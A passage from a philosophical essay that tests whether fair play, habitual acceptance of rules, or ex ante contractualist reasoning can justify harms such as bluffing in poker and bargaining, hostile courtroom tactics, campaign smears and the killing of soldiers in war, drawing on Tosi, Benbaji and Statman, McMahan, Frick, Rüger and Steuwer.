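2. The practice can provide that benefit only if participants may use a certain tactic on one another, which would otherwise be wrong.
3. The other participants put up with the tactic when someone uses it on them.
4. You have willingly accepted the benefit, knowing that the tactic is part of the practice.
5. Anyone who willingly accepts the benefits of a fair scheme owes the other members a fair share of the burdens that produce them.
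6. Exposure to the tactic is your share of those burdens.
7. So the other participants do not wrong you when they use the tactic on you.

The fair play argument does not require that a person agreed to the practice, so it suits Applbaum's football player, who wears a shirt to deny consent to tackles, better than any appeal to consent.

The second premise limits the argument most, and someone who defends sharp tactics might use Tosi's discussion of a lifeboat to weaken it. The philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a leaking boat whose passengers choose Bob to make a plan. Bob tells everyone to bail out water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts, and pay $50 to Sally, who helped him get elected. Huemer thinks that fairness requires you only to bail. Tosi objects that people who must cooperate often disagree about what works. If each passenger will bail only when the others are bound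 by her favourite rule, and useless rules bind nobody, the boat sinks. Tosi concludes that fair play can require people to follow ineffective rules as long as the whole system works.

Bob's rules would not support a negotiator who argued likewise that bluffing need not be useful in itself, so long as bargaining as a whole is. His rules tell the passengers to do things, and each passenger who doesn't do them lets the others down. A rule about bluffing only permits it, so a negotiator who never bluffs lets nobody down. Dropping the tactic does not harm the cooperation unless the practice depends on it. The second premise should therefore stay as it is, at least for tactics that would otherwise be wrong.

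### Poker, where the argument works

Everyone at a poker table has chosen to play, but they can't all win money. If six friends bring £50 each, they will have £300 between them at the end of the evening, however well they play. So the benefit that winners and losers share must be the game itself, including the chance to win.

Poker needs bluffing. If nobody could bluff, a large bet would reveal a strong hand, the others would fold, and there would be little left to play. Each player also bears the burden of not knowing whether to believe the others. All the premises seem true, and they explain an unfairness that assumption of risk left unexplained. Strudler thought it would be unfair to expect a table of poker players to change their game for Paolo, the man who announces that nobody may lie to him. His demand is unfair because granting it would spoil the game that he and the others came to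 play, even though he won't bluff them either and so asks for no privilege that he denies to them.

It is debatable whether Paolo accepts a benefit, since he joins in disgust, to teach the others a lesson, and may not enjoy the game at all. If he doesn't, the argument from fair play doesn't quite apply to him, and the other players must answer his complaint by pointing out that he knew the risk.

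The same argument excludes some lies told at the table. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Honour Among Thieves* describes a hand of Texas hold 'em in which The-G lied to Mountain Mike, and it took five people to stop Mike from hitting him. The lie broke no formal rule, but the essay judges it out of bounds even for poker. The second premise can explain how a lie can be out of bounds without breaking a rule. Suppose a player falsely announces a flush after the betting is over, hoping his opponent will throw away the winning cards unseen. Poker would be just as good without that lie, so an opponent who has happily put up with bluffs all evening doesn't owe it to anyone to put up with this one.

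### Haggling over a price

A buyer and a seller who strike a deal both benefit willingly. The buyer in the earlier example, who would pay up to $92,000 for the house, gains $6,000 if she pays $86,000. Someone who falsely tells her "nothing under $90,000" needs to show that bargaining depends on such lies.

Sherwood quotes James Michelman, who says that economic competition leaves people no choice but to negotiate by deception. But Sherwood argues that lying in negotiations is unnecessary and usually hurts the liar in the end. Even if he is wrong about the harm to the liar, the fair-play argument fails, because a lie can be very useful to the seller without being necessary to the practice. People manage to trade without lying. For example, supermarkets mark their prices, and a house seller can invite sealed bids. Strudler values exaggerated offers for the signal they send, but a seller can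 send it without lying by asking for $90,000 and coming down slowly.

The third premise is doubtful too, because not all negotiators lie. Sherwood cites a simulated sale involving a faulty hard drive, in which 39 per cent of 148 students lied when asked a direct question and 25 per cent lied without being asked. In another study, at least 80 per cent of students in each of eight countries misstated their company's production capacity. These lies were about facts rather than lowest prices, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that how often negotiators lie varies a great deal with the situation.

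If many negotiators are honest, fair play may count against the bluffer. Hart's principle protects people who restrict their own liberty. A rule that lets everyone bluff restricts nobody, but honest negotiators restrict themselves by not bluffing. A bluff works because enough of them do this that a statement like "nothing under $90,000" is still worth believing. The bluffer takes advantage of their restraint without sharing it, much as a fare-dodger takes advantage of other passengers' fares.

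### In court and on the campaign trail

A plaintiff accepts the benefit of the courts in Simmons's sense, because she goes to them for it, but a defendant doesn't, at least in the lawsuit against her. Over her lifetime the defendant has received the benefits of a legal order, and on Klosko's account that may be enough to oblige her, since hardly anyone could live an acceptable life without one. The same holds for a witness who has to give up a day's work to testify. Fair play explains rather well why she should, since other people have had to do it so that courts can settle disputes, and she has been safer because they did.

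A plaintiff's obligation to the courts depends on what they need to function, and they don't need humiliating questions or invented delays. Plaintiffs don't accept such treatment by suing, either. Freedman's case for determined lawyers doesn't justify every tactic they might try.

Another difficulty is that the practice itself may be unfair. Tosi points out that a basketball game can be fair even if one school is much richer than the other, because fair play concerns only the rules of the game. An uncomfortable team bus doesn't make the game unfair, but a smaller rim for one team does. A creditor can say that a debtor without a lawyer is like the team with the bad bus, since the rules let both sides hire one. But when a court demands a formal written answer by a tight deadline and decides the case against anyone who fails to file it, its own rules make it harder for an unrepresented person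 to win. That is closer to the smaller rim, and fair play gives people little reason to accept a scheme that treats them so unequally.

The fair-play argument fails more plainly for the election smear. The opponent willingly benefits from elections, since she is standing in one, and so do most voters. But elections let citizens choose their government on the basis of what the candidates are like, and a false story about a candidate's record makes it harder for them to do that. The strategist's best reply is that elections need free speech, and that a government with the power to punish campaign lies would use it against its critics. This is a good reason for the law to tolerate some smears, but it doesn't give the strategist a reason to spread them, because free speech doesn't depend on her doing so.

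Her opponent also hasn't been free-riding if she has run an honest campaign, because she has put up with other people's attacks and given voters accurate information. It would be strange to tell her that fairness requires her to put up with more.

### What a free-rider loses

Even if all its factual premises are true, the argument's last step, from what someone owes to what others may do to her, is open to doubt. The fare-dodger owes £3. The railway may ask her for it, and may charge a penalty if its rules provide for one, but another passenger may not take the money from her purse or hit her for not paying. By refusing to do her share, she seems to lose the right to complain that others are getting away without paying, but to keep the rights she had before she boarded.

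A person can owe a contribution to a practice and still have a complaint if others take it from her body without her consent. Suppose the people of a remote town take turns donating to a blood bank, and one woman has had several transfusions from it but never donates. She may be treating her neighbours unfairly, but they still may not draw her blood while she sleeps, even if they take no more than her share.

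The best reply is that the blood bank and the railway ask people to hand something over, which they can refuse to do, whereas the burden at a poker table is exposure to bluffs. Paolo can't owe the other players that exposure and also keep a right that they never bluff him, since keeping the right would exempt him from his share. Unlike the fare-dodger, he can't lose his right to complain of unfairness and still keep his right not to be deceived.

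Tosi's work on political authority gives this reply some support. William Edmundson had argued that fair play can't generate a power right, an ability to change what other people are obliged to do. Tosi answers that it can, because the rules of a scheme determine how its beneficiaries must repay the others. He extends this idea to the state's right to rule in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*. If benefiting from a scheme can put someone under another's authority, it is less surprising that it could also remove one of her claims against the other members. But this doesn't show that benefiting removes a claim against deception or injury, since a right to make rules for people doesn't establish a right to lie to them.

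The reply also has limits that fair play shares with consent. Simmons argued that the principle seems to apply even to criminals, who may owe one another a share of the burdens of a robbery. Tosi answers that a hired killer who refuses to kill raises the same difficulty for consent. Either his agreement creates no obligation, or his duty not to murder far outweighs that obligation. Whichever is right, no one could be obliged to let others kill her, however much she had benefited. Applbaum accepts that if some ways of treating people are never allowed, no permission for them can arise.

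The reply seems good enough for a bluff over a few pounds. It is less convincing for a tackle that might injure the football player, since the others could protect their game by sending him off instead. Fair play therefore works best as a justification for small harms to someone who has insisted on joining in.

### Complaining about what one would do oneself

People who defend a sharp tactic often have a weaker argument in mind, which is that someone who has benefited from the practice and would have used the same tactic can't consistently complain about it. For example, Abe may have been willing to pay full price for the packaging machine when he told Zach he would need a discount. If so, he would look foolish complaining that Zach had lied about what his boss would allow.

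Inconsistency is a fault in the person complaining and doesn't show that the act was permissible. When one pickpocket steals another's wallet, the victim's indignation is hard to take seriously, but the thief should still return the wallet, and a passer-by who has never stolen anything can tell him so. G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) distinguishes whether an act deserves condemnation from who is in a position to condemn it.

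The charge of inconsistency shows that Abe must judge both lies by the same standard. He can consider both wrong or both permissible, and the charge doesn't settle which. He may owe Zach an apology before he can decently ask for one.

The person complaining may not have been willing to use the tactic, and even someone who does use it can consistently want to abolish it. A candidate who runs attack advertisements because her opponent does might vote for a law against them, just as a person can favour higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra. She can still complain that the contest forces both of them to behave like this, though not that her opponent is uniquely wicked.

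The argument also works only against people who share the fault. The patients who may pay more for medicine because of Zach's lie haven't bluffed anyone, and Abe's willingness to lie doesn't weaken their complaint.

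## Whether following fair rules waives rights: drivers and soldiers

Fair play may justify bluffing in poker, but it is a weak reason to break someone's collarbone, let alone kill him. In *War by Agreement*, Benbaji and Statman (2019) offer a theory meant to justify even killing. They hold that people who habitually follow a fair and useful set of rules thereby consent to them and give up some of their rights. They conclude that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers whichever side is in the right.

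Like Locke, Benbaji and Statman assume that people have rights, including a right not to be killed, before they agree to anything. But they think that a person can waive such rights simply by living according to social rules.

### Two drivers, with and without lanes

Benbaji and Statman's main examples are about traffic. In one, Anna is driving on an ordinary road when she suddenly faces a danger that will kill her unless she swerves into the oncoming lane. If she swerves, she will hit and kill Beth, who is driving on her own side. Benbaji and Statman expect most people to agree that Anna may not swerve, even to save her own life.

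In another version, Anna is frightened and swerves anyway, and this time she is the one who will die if the cars collide. Beth could avoid her only by driving off the road into an abyss. Benbaji and Statman think Beth may stay in her lane even though she knows this will kill Anna.

The last version is set in the Sahara, where there are no lanes and no rules about who gives way. An animal blocks Anna's path, and she will die unless she moves left, where she will hit and kill Beth. They think Anna may move in this case, and Beth may equally do what she must to save herself. Anna still may not move if the crash would kill them both, since Beth would then die without Anna being saved.

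Anna is as innocent on the road as in the desert when the danger appears, so the moral difference between the two cases must come from the lanes. Which side a country drives on is arbitrary, yet it determines whether Anna may save herself at Beth's expense.

Benbaji and Statman argue that Anna would do something much worse by swerving than breach a duty to obey the law. Most drivers break traffic laws regularly, and few people think it serious. If swerving were only an illegal lane change, Anna's interest in staying alive would easily outweigh it. They think swerving would be close to homicide, so the convention has changed what she owes Beth as well as what she owes the state.

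This is convincing, but it isn't yet an example of someone waiving a right not to be killed. Even in the desert, Beth didn't have to drive into an abyss to save Anna. The lanes take away Anna's freedom to swerve and give Beth a claim that Anna stay in her lane. They don't permit either woman to kill somebody she would otherwise have had to spare.

A speed limit is a better example of a waiver. Benbaji (2011), in *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience*, discusses people who die in an accident under a limit of seventy miles an hour. The limit did not benefit them, but everyone may have had good reason beforehand to prefer it to the slower, duller journeys of a lower limit. On Benbaji and Statman's view, anyone who drives, or even gets into a car, allows others to put her at risk if they follow the rules. That seems right for a small risk that she also imposes on them,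 though one could equally say that she assumed the risk.

### Benefit, fairness and habit

Benbaji and Statman set three conditions that rules must meet before following them can waive anyone's rights. *Mutual Benefit* requires that, on the evidence available beforehand, each person can expect to do better under the rules than under other feasible arrangements. The parties know their own sex, income and religion but not what will happen to them, so a rule can meet this condition even if Anna later dies because of it. The rule also doesn't have to be the best one imaginable. If driving on the left turned out to be slightly safer, a country's rule of driving on the right would still be binding.

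*Fairness* excludes arrangements that create or entrench unjust inequalities, especially through exploitation, oppression or subordination. To show why they need this condition, Benbaji and Statman describe a contract in which slaves promise to obey and their masters promise to stop using violence. Both sides gain, since the masters no longer need to use force and the slaves no longer suffer it. But the contract doesn't bind the slaves, who may still drive out their masters by force if they can, because it is an improvement only when compared with a grossly unjust starting point.

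*Actuality* requires that most members of the relevant community follow the rules. If the rules are also fair and beneficial, a person who belongs to the society and takes part in its practices gives others reason to presume that she freely accepts them. She doesn't have to know all the details or endorse the rules explicitly, as long as she is disposed to follow them.

A simpler reason the slaves' promise doesn't bind them is that they made it under threat. Benbaji and Statman can't rely on that reason alone, because they also want to count the consent of conscripts as valid. They therefore need their Fairness condition to explain much of what free choice explains in ordinary accounts of consent, such as why some promises don't bind.

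### Why soldiers might accept the rule

Under the laws of war, soldiers on both sides may kill enemy soldiers, and neither side may punish the other's merely for fighting. Benbaji and Statman think the moral position matches the legal one, so an invading soldier does not wrong the defender he shoots.

They argue that states would be better off if they all disarmed, but no authority could enforce an agreement to do so, so each needs an army to deter attack. An army deters better if its soldiers obey without first checking that the war is just. The soldiers also benefit, because the army protects them and their heavier burden of serving lasts only a few years.

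Jeff McMahan disputes the benefit in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that if soldiers had to judge whether their cause was just, there would be fewer unjust wars and fewer soldiers would die. Benbaji and Statman answer that governments would then use more propaganda, that a pilot with doubts might delay a justified surprise attack, and that states would find it harder to deter enemies by bluffing. All these predictions are guesses, because nobody has tried such a system. Replying to an earlier version of the theory in *Benbaji on killing in war and 'the war convention'* (2010), Steinhoff points out that people may gain more from their neighbours' armies being less obedient than from their own being efficient. Similarly, a flamethrower might help you fend off a gang, but you would be less safe if everyone carried one.

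Steinhoff also doubts that all states gain equally from the equal rule, since Finland or Costa Rica is much less likely than Russia or the United States to start an unjust war. In *Response to Five Critics* (2022), Benbaji and Statman maintain that the rule benefits weak and strong states alike. A weak state does gain if its captured soldiers are safe from prosecution, but a rule that protects prisoners is different from a rule that makes it permissible to shoot soldiers in combat.

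### Enlisting and the boxing match

Thomas Hurka (2007) bases his argument for the equality of soldiers on their choice to enlist. In *Liability and just cause*, he says that volunteers permit enemy soldiers to kill them during a declared war, much as boxers permit punches during a bout. He admits that a boxer agrees to each bout separately, whereas a soldier gives up his right not to be killed, and does so for all enemy soldiers in all future wars.

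Hurka considers a contract in which one man pays another $100,000 a year for ten years in return for a right to kill him at the end. Most people would say that the buyer may not kill him, and many think nobody can give up the right to life so completely. Hurka replies that a soldier gives up less than the seller does. The soldier keeps his right to fight back, his enemies give up their right not to be killed by him, and he can withdraw by deserting or surrendering. If he stays, his permission can be seen as renewed from moment to moment, which makes it more like a dying patient's request than an irrevocable sale.

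Withdrawing is harder than this suggests. Deserters may go to prison, and armies have often shot them. Simmons's board members could refuse without serious loss, and a boxer can stop the fight by telling the referee, but a soldier under shellfire has nobody to surrender to.

McMahan denies that enlisting is consent to being attacked. He says a soldier accepts the risk of attack without permitting it, like someone who risks a mugging by walking through a dangerous neighbourhood. He imagines a Pole who enlists in 1939 and puts on a uniform so that the Germans will shoot at him and not at civilians. Although the man is trying to draw their fire, he isn't giving them permission to shoot him.

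In a passage that the Open University reprints as *III Consent*, McMahan adds that even if soldiers did consent to being killed, that wouldn't be enough to justify killing them in an unjust war. It is generally wrong to kill someone in a duel even if he agreed to fight, and an unjust war has other victims, whose complaints a soldier's consent can't remove. Hurka accepts a similar limit. He thinks unjust soldiers act wrongly whenever they harm civilians, even by accident, because they have no just cause that could make the harm proportionate, so they can fight permissibly only in something like a purely naval war. This limit doesn't settle whether they wrong the enemy soldiers they kill.

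Benbaji answers the Polish example by comparing enlistment to marriage. A devout couple might believe that marriage can never end, but if they marry in a country that allows divorce, either may leave, because the law defines the institution they entered. In the same way, he says, international law defines the role of a soldier, and anyone who takes on that role accepts its terms. He calls this a sociological claim and doesn't assume that soldiers silently think, "I waive my right".

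The example supports Benbaji less than he needs. The husband has a legal right to leave, but his wife can still complain that he broke a vow they both meant for life. Benbaji grants that the couple's beliefs matter to their relationship, though not to the legal status of their marriage. Whether an invader wrongs the man he shoots is likewise a question about what they owe each other, so a legal definition alone can't answer it.

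### The conscript and the invaded country

Suppose a country calls up a nineteen-year-old the week its neighbour invades. He would go to prison if he refused, and he wouldn't have become a soldier without the invasion.

Benbaji and Statman say that even a reluctant conscript consents. Following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, they argue that he decides to join, just as a mugger's victim, unlike a pickpocket's, decides to hand over his wallet. But that decision doesn't give the mugger a right to keep the wallet. Their better example is a man who boxes only because he needs money to save his child's life. He can't complain when his opponent hits him, because his opponent had nothing to do with his troubles.

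That may be a good answer to a conscript in the invading army. If a defender shoots him, the conscript can blame his own government for forcing him to fight, but not the defender. But it is a bad answer to the nineteen-year-old, because the soldiers he faces are carrying out the invasion that put him in uniform.

Steinhoff's version of the boxing match fits him better. Late one night in a gym, a thug is beating up an old man in the boxing ring, where the old man had always wanted to stand. The man's son climbs in to stop the thug. Nobody would say that the son has agreed to box, that he may not kick the thug in the groin, or that the thug may now hit him back.

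Benbaji and Statman accept an awkward consequence of their view. If an unjust invader attacks Nicaragua, which has an army, the invader's troops violate no rights by killing Nicaraguan soldiers. If it attacks Costa Rica, which has no army, and civilians take up arms, killing them is impermissible. Benbaji and Statman rightly say that organisation also changes people's rights in banks, prisons and universities. But it is hard to see why a conscript should lose his complaint against an attacker because he defends his town in uniform rather than as a civilian.

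The best evidence that soldiers do take on moral duties with their role is a case about false surrender. Bob, fighting on the just side, walks towards the enemy with a white flag so that his comrades can shoot the soldiers who come out to capture him. Tamar, a hostage, pretends to faint so that she can grab a terrorist's pistol and shoot him and his companion. Most people admire Tamar and condemn Bob, although both face an unjust threat. Benbaji and Statman say this is because Bob accepted the rules of war. But those rules restrict what Bob may do, as the lanes restrict Anna. The danger that false surrenders create for soldiers who really want to give up can also explain his duty, even if he never waived his right not to be killed.

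### What is left of consent

People who doubt that residents tacitly consent to their government usually say, as Hume did, that the residents had no real choice. Benbaji and Statman's idea of acceptance avoids this objection because a person can accept rules that she doesn't know in detail, doesn't endorse and can't easily escape, provided that the rules are fair and beneficial and she goes along with them.

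A review of *War by Agreement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that acceptance is too weak to waive a right to life. Benbaji and Statman take the concept of acceptance from H. L. A. Hart, who used it to explain how a social rule exists, not why it binds anyone morally. Hart allowed that people may accept rules out of habit or self-interest, even while thinking them morally objectionable. The review questions whether China's leader could waive his citizens' rights by signing a treaty, since they may accept his rule without endorsing it.

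Benbaji and Statman could reply that a treaty binds such people if decent individuals would have entered it themselves. But the review points out that it would then make no difference whether a leader signed or refused a good treaty. The justification has become *hypothetical consent*, the consent people would have given if asked, and nobody needs to have actually agreed to anything.

Benbaji denies that he has made consent unnecessary. He says consent separates his view from fair play, since a citizen who never enlists is not bound by the soldier's role, however much she benefits from the army. On his view, a reluctant conscript is bound because by joining she creates expectations, which are reasonable because the rules are fair and beneficial. But if her unwillingness makes no difference, joining shows only which rules apply to her, not that she has decided to permit anything.

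This extends the argument to many more people, but only by giving up what made consent a good answer to a complaint. A boxer's consent counts against him because he could have withheld it. Strudler thought the football player's shirt was enough to withhold it. On Benbaji and Statman's view, it would make no difference if a conscript wore a badge saying that invaders have no right to shoot him.

The theory does better as a defence of small risks under rules that everyone follows. A driver in her first week may never have thought about the risks she is accepting, but it seems fair to expose her to other people's careful driving. The fairness and usefulness of the rules explain this well enough without appeal to her consent, but they don't so easily explain why an invader may kill someone defending his home.

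Benbaji tries to make this last claim easier to accept by saying that the invaded soldier has still been wronged, but only by the state that ordered the attack. He compares the invader to an executioner who carries out a mistaken sentence, for which the state is responsible. He and Statman add that soldiers may refuse to fight, and that people acting in a role ought to refuse when they know they are about to do serious and unjust harm. But an executioner acts after a trial in a court that is supposed to be impartial, while the nineteen-year-old had no hearing before the other country's government decided to attack.

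Steinhoff's example of a political transition also suggests a less ambitious way to defend treating soldiers equally. An opposition movement agrees that a dictatorship's officials will never face punishment if they hand over power on a fixed date. Some of the movement's members are still in prison and will be tortured until then. These prisoners may sensibly accept the agreement, but it would be absurd to say that they have waived their right not to be tortured in the meantime. A conscript can likewise accept that nobody will prosecute enemy soldiers merely for fighting, since the same rule protects him if they capture him, and still hold that the one who shoots him wrongs him.

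## Ex ante contractualism and the people a practice is bound to harm

One defence of the rules of war appeals to hypothetical consent. It holds that even a conscript who never wanted to fight would have accepted the rules if asked in peacetime. People defend courts and markets in the same way, since few of those who lose out under them chose them.

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weak kind of contract. He imagined owning a painting whose value he didn't know. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. If a buyer offers him $100 on Wednesday and points out that Dworkin would have accepted it on Monday, Dworkin may still refuse to sell.

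Hypothetical consent matters in some cases. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious woman because nobody can ask her and she would almost certainly want the operation. If she wakes up and refuses, what she would have said no longer matters. A defendant in a lawsuit can answer for herself, and she may well be refusing. Dworkin allowed that the reasons a person would have had for agreeing to a rule may be good reasons to hold her to it, but he thought the imagined agreement added nothing to them.

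### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defended contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who rejects a principle must base her objection on what it does to a person in her own position. She can't add other people's complaints to hers, and she can't reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more heavily.

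In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Each viewer's loss is trivial beside Jones's pain, so we should rescue him however many people are watching. A utilitarian, who adds everyone's benefits and burdens together, has to say that the combined losses of enough viewers would outweigh his pain.

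The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be hurt, and almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that principles that never add up harms would forbid all action if extended to ordinary risky conduct. Suppose a city builds a long bridge, and past experience suggests that one of its thousand workers will die. *Ex ante* contractualists judge the project by each worker's prospects beforehand, so the strongest complaint against it is about a one in a thousand chance of death. *Ex post* contractualists judge it by how people will foreseeably end up, so the strongest complaint is about death itself, even though nobody yet knows who will die.

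Scanlon first defended the ex post version. Rüger (2018) notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting Johann Frick's work.

### Frick's three vaccines

An example from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) became central to the debate. In it, a virus will kill a million children unless somebody produces one of three vaccines, and every child will get the same vaccine.

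- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already name because of a known genetic trait.

About 1,000 children die under either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. Ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1 over both, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who needs crutches. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

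Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 starts with a single child. Rüger illustrates it with a girl called Ann, setting a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of each other child, and Frick sees no reason to choose differently for a million of them. If Ann dies, her parents can at least be told that the people who chose the vaccine did what was best for her given everything they knew.

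Nobody could say that to the parents of a child with the genetic trait, because everybody knew that Vaccine 1 was worth 8 to the child and Vaccine 3 was worth nothing. Frick distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and knowing of a particular person that they will die.

### Ten people out of ten thousand

Suppose a practice gives each of 10,000 people 10 units of benefit and imposes a loss of 1,000 units on each of ten of them. It produces 100,000 units of benefit and 10,000 of loss, so the net gain is 90,000.

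If nobody can tell who the ten will be, each person has a one in a thousand chance of losing 1,000 units, which is an expected loss of 1. Everyone therefore expects to gain 9. An ex ante contractualist permits the practice, since nobody has a complaint against it beforehand and everybody would have one against a ban.

Now suppose we know the ten by name before the practice begins, which makes them *identifiable losers*. Each of them ends up 990 units worse off, while each of the others would lose only 10 under a ban. An ex ante contractualist now forbids the practice. An ex post contractualist forbids it in both cases, because somebody will end up 990 units worse off either way. A utilitarian permits it in both, because the total is still 90,000.

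So only the ex ante contractualist changes her answer when she learns the names of the ten. That seems right if she learns from the names that the ten never had a chance of gaining, but odd if they were always going to lose and a clerk has merely found the list.

### Rüger's glass boxes

Rüger builds his main objection on this oddity. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones. Debris from the heavy boxes would leave each hostage in them permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale where full health is 10. If you refuse to choose, he kills all 26. You can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box. Contractualists of both kinds will spare her, since her death is far worse than any one person's scars.

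Then Rüger makes the boxes opaque, so that neither you nor the hostages know who is where. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, a prospect worth 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage's prospect is worth 9.52. Although only the transparency of the glass has changed, an ex ante contractualist now has to let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

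Rüger says that this adds up small harms, which contractualists set out to avoid doing. The number of hostages determines the outcome, even though it doesn't affect how badly anyone is hurt. On his figures, with only 19 heavy boxes, every hostage would do better if the villain spared the ordinary box, but with 21 or more, the person inside it dies.

Frick calls his approach counting the numbers without aggregating. More hostages make each one less likely to die, so the numbers affect each person's own prospects, and no one's complaint is added to anyone else's. Every hostage, thinking only of herself, would ask the villain to shoot at the ordinary box. This is a good reply to the charge that Frick is really a utilitarian, but it relies on what people would agree to in ignorance. Zeta would ask for this only because she doesn't know where she is standing, just as Dworkin would have sold his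 painting only because he didn't know what it was worth.

Frick admits that his theory can also favour known people too much. In another of his cases, a rescue would save a trapped miner from certain death, but the same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 future miners, saving two lives on average. Frick rescues the trapped man, because his complaint is stronger than that of anyone facing an extra 2 per cent risk. With 1,000 future miners, the safety spending would save about twenty lives, and Frick thinks that choosing the rescue would then go too far. He would decide that case by a principle from outside contractualism, such as concern for the number of lives lost. Rüger answers that an ex post contractualist could use the same principle to permit Vaccine 2, so Frick's version loses much of its advantage.

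### The luckless and the doomed

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer (2021) keeps the ex ante approach but argues that it should depend on whether the victim's fate is already settled when we act, not on whether we can name the victim.

In one of Steuwer's cases, the government can stop a deadly pathogen in either of two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson of Florida loses a leg. In the second, dust spreads over forty million Californians and kills exactly one of them, who has a certain genetic predisposition. That person's risk of death is 100 per cent, although each Californian's risk seems tiny because nobody knows who has the predisposition. Steuwer therefore thinks the government should choose the first way. If a giant roulette wheel instead picked the victim at random after the decision, no Californian would be certain to die beforehand, and Steuwer would let the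 government choose the second way. He calls the person with the predisposition *doomed* and the person the wheel picks *luckless*.

The distinction helps explain when hypothetical consent should count. The doomed Californian would accept the dust only because she lacks a fact about herself, and Steuwer gives no weight to an agreement that depends on such ignorance. People under the wheel have no such fact to discover, so they would accept the risk even if they knew everything about themselves.

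The three versions disagree about the 10,000 people as follows.

| What we know about the ten losers | Frick | Steuwer | Ex post contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| We know their names | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| They are already certain to lose, but nobody can find out who they are | Permit | Forbid | Forbid |
| Chance will pick them later | Permit | Permit | Forbid |

Steuwer accepts that a vaccine with rare fatal side effects may be easier to justify if the deaths come from random mutations rather than inherited genes. That is hard to explain to a parent, since the child dies either way. Rüger also doubts whether truly random events exist. If they don't, every victim is bound to be harmed from the start, and Steuwer's version would seem to forbid about as much as the ex post version.

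### Defending the ex post version

Ex post contractualists must explain how they can permit aviation and bridges. Steuwer adds a puzzle about scale. Every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless officials release a chemical that gives each resident a one in forty million chance of death. If the state decides, there is about a 63 per cent chance that somebody dies, and an ex post contractualist may well forbid the release. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1 per cent, which may be low enough to allow. So every county could be allowed to do what the state may not, although each resident's risk is the same either way, and it is hard to say whom the state would wrong.

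*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) lists Sune Holm as a defender of the ex post version. Holm thinks Frick moves too quickly from one child to a million. It may be sensible to give Ann Vaccine 2, but if it fails and she dies, the act may still have wronged her. With one child this is very unlikely. With a million, we know beforehand that the act will wrong somebody, which is a reason to decide against it. This explains why the number of children could matter without anybody's complaint getting stronger. But it will not persuade someone who thinks that Ann's parents would have no complaint.

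Suikkanen tries to combine the two versions. He judges principles by how people end up but lets them complain about risk as well as harm. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and about both the risk and the harm if it does. In the vaccine case, a child who dies from Vaccine 2 can complain of death and of having faced a small risk of it. A child who gets Vaccine 1 can complain of a paralysed leg and of having been certain to get one. If complaints about risk are weighty enough, the combined complaint of the child who gets Vaccine 1 is stronger, and we should choose Vaccine 2.

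This seems to count the leg twice. Suikkanen also leaves open how heavily risk should weigh, and says only that some versions of his theory give the answers that ex ante contractualists want. So the theory can fit our judgements about vaccines, but we need those judgements first to set the weight. The theory is also unlikely to justify the practice with 10,000 people, because each person who would miss out under a ban loses only 10 units, and even a certain loss of 10 is small compared with a loss of 990.

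In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argued that ex post contractualists should distinguish between victims who certainly exist and victims who may not. In one case, you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a man in front of you, or destroy a sealed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Zameska says that you must destroy the box, even though the chance of a death is the same. The man's *standpoint*, the position from which he could object, is *definite* because somebody occupies it, whereas the standpoint of the person who may be in the box is *indefinite*. If you fire at the man and the box is empty, you have put him at risk for the sake of nobody, and you can't justify that to him.

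The argument is persuasive for one man and one box. But if the box has a one in six chance of containing a hundred people, Zameska's view still seems to favour destroying it. Zameska replies that this follows from contractualism's general refusal to add up harms. That is true, but anyone who finds the result incredible may take it as a reason to give up contractualism.

A lawyer who attacks a truthful witness may say that future defendants will suffer if lawyers hold back. Zameska's distinction does little to help the witness answer this argument. Nobody can name those defendants, but somebody will certainly be on trial next year, so their standpoint is as definite as hers.

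### When the loser has a name

Almost everyone might prefer beforehand to live in a country with courts, even knowing that the courts will treat some people badly. But the lawyer who questions a woman accused of cheating her partner knows who she is. If her prospects beforehand justify having courts, we still need an argument that they also justify how he treats her.

Frick's own theory suggests that they don't, at least without a further argument. Scanlon worried that ex ante contractualists would have to accept a rule that picks a few people at random for painful, dangerous medical experiments. Everybody might gain from such a rule in expectation, since the research would benefit them all and hardly anyone would be picked. Frick's answer, as Suikkanen describes it, is a *decomposition test*. When an activity has several stages, each voluntary act must be justifiable to each person at the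 time somebody does it. The experiments fail this test because, even if the draw can be justified to everyone, strapping an unwilling man to the table can't be justified to him.

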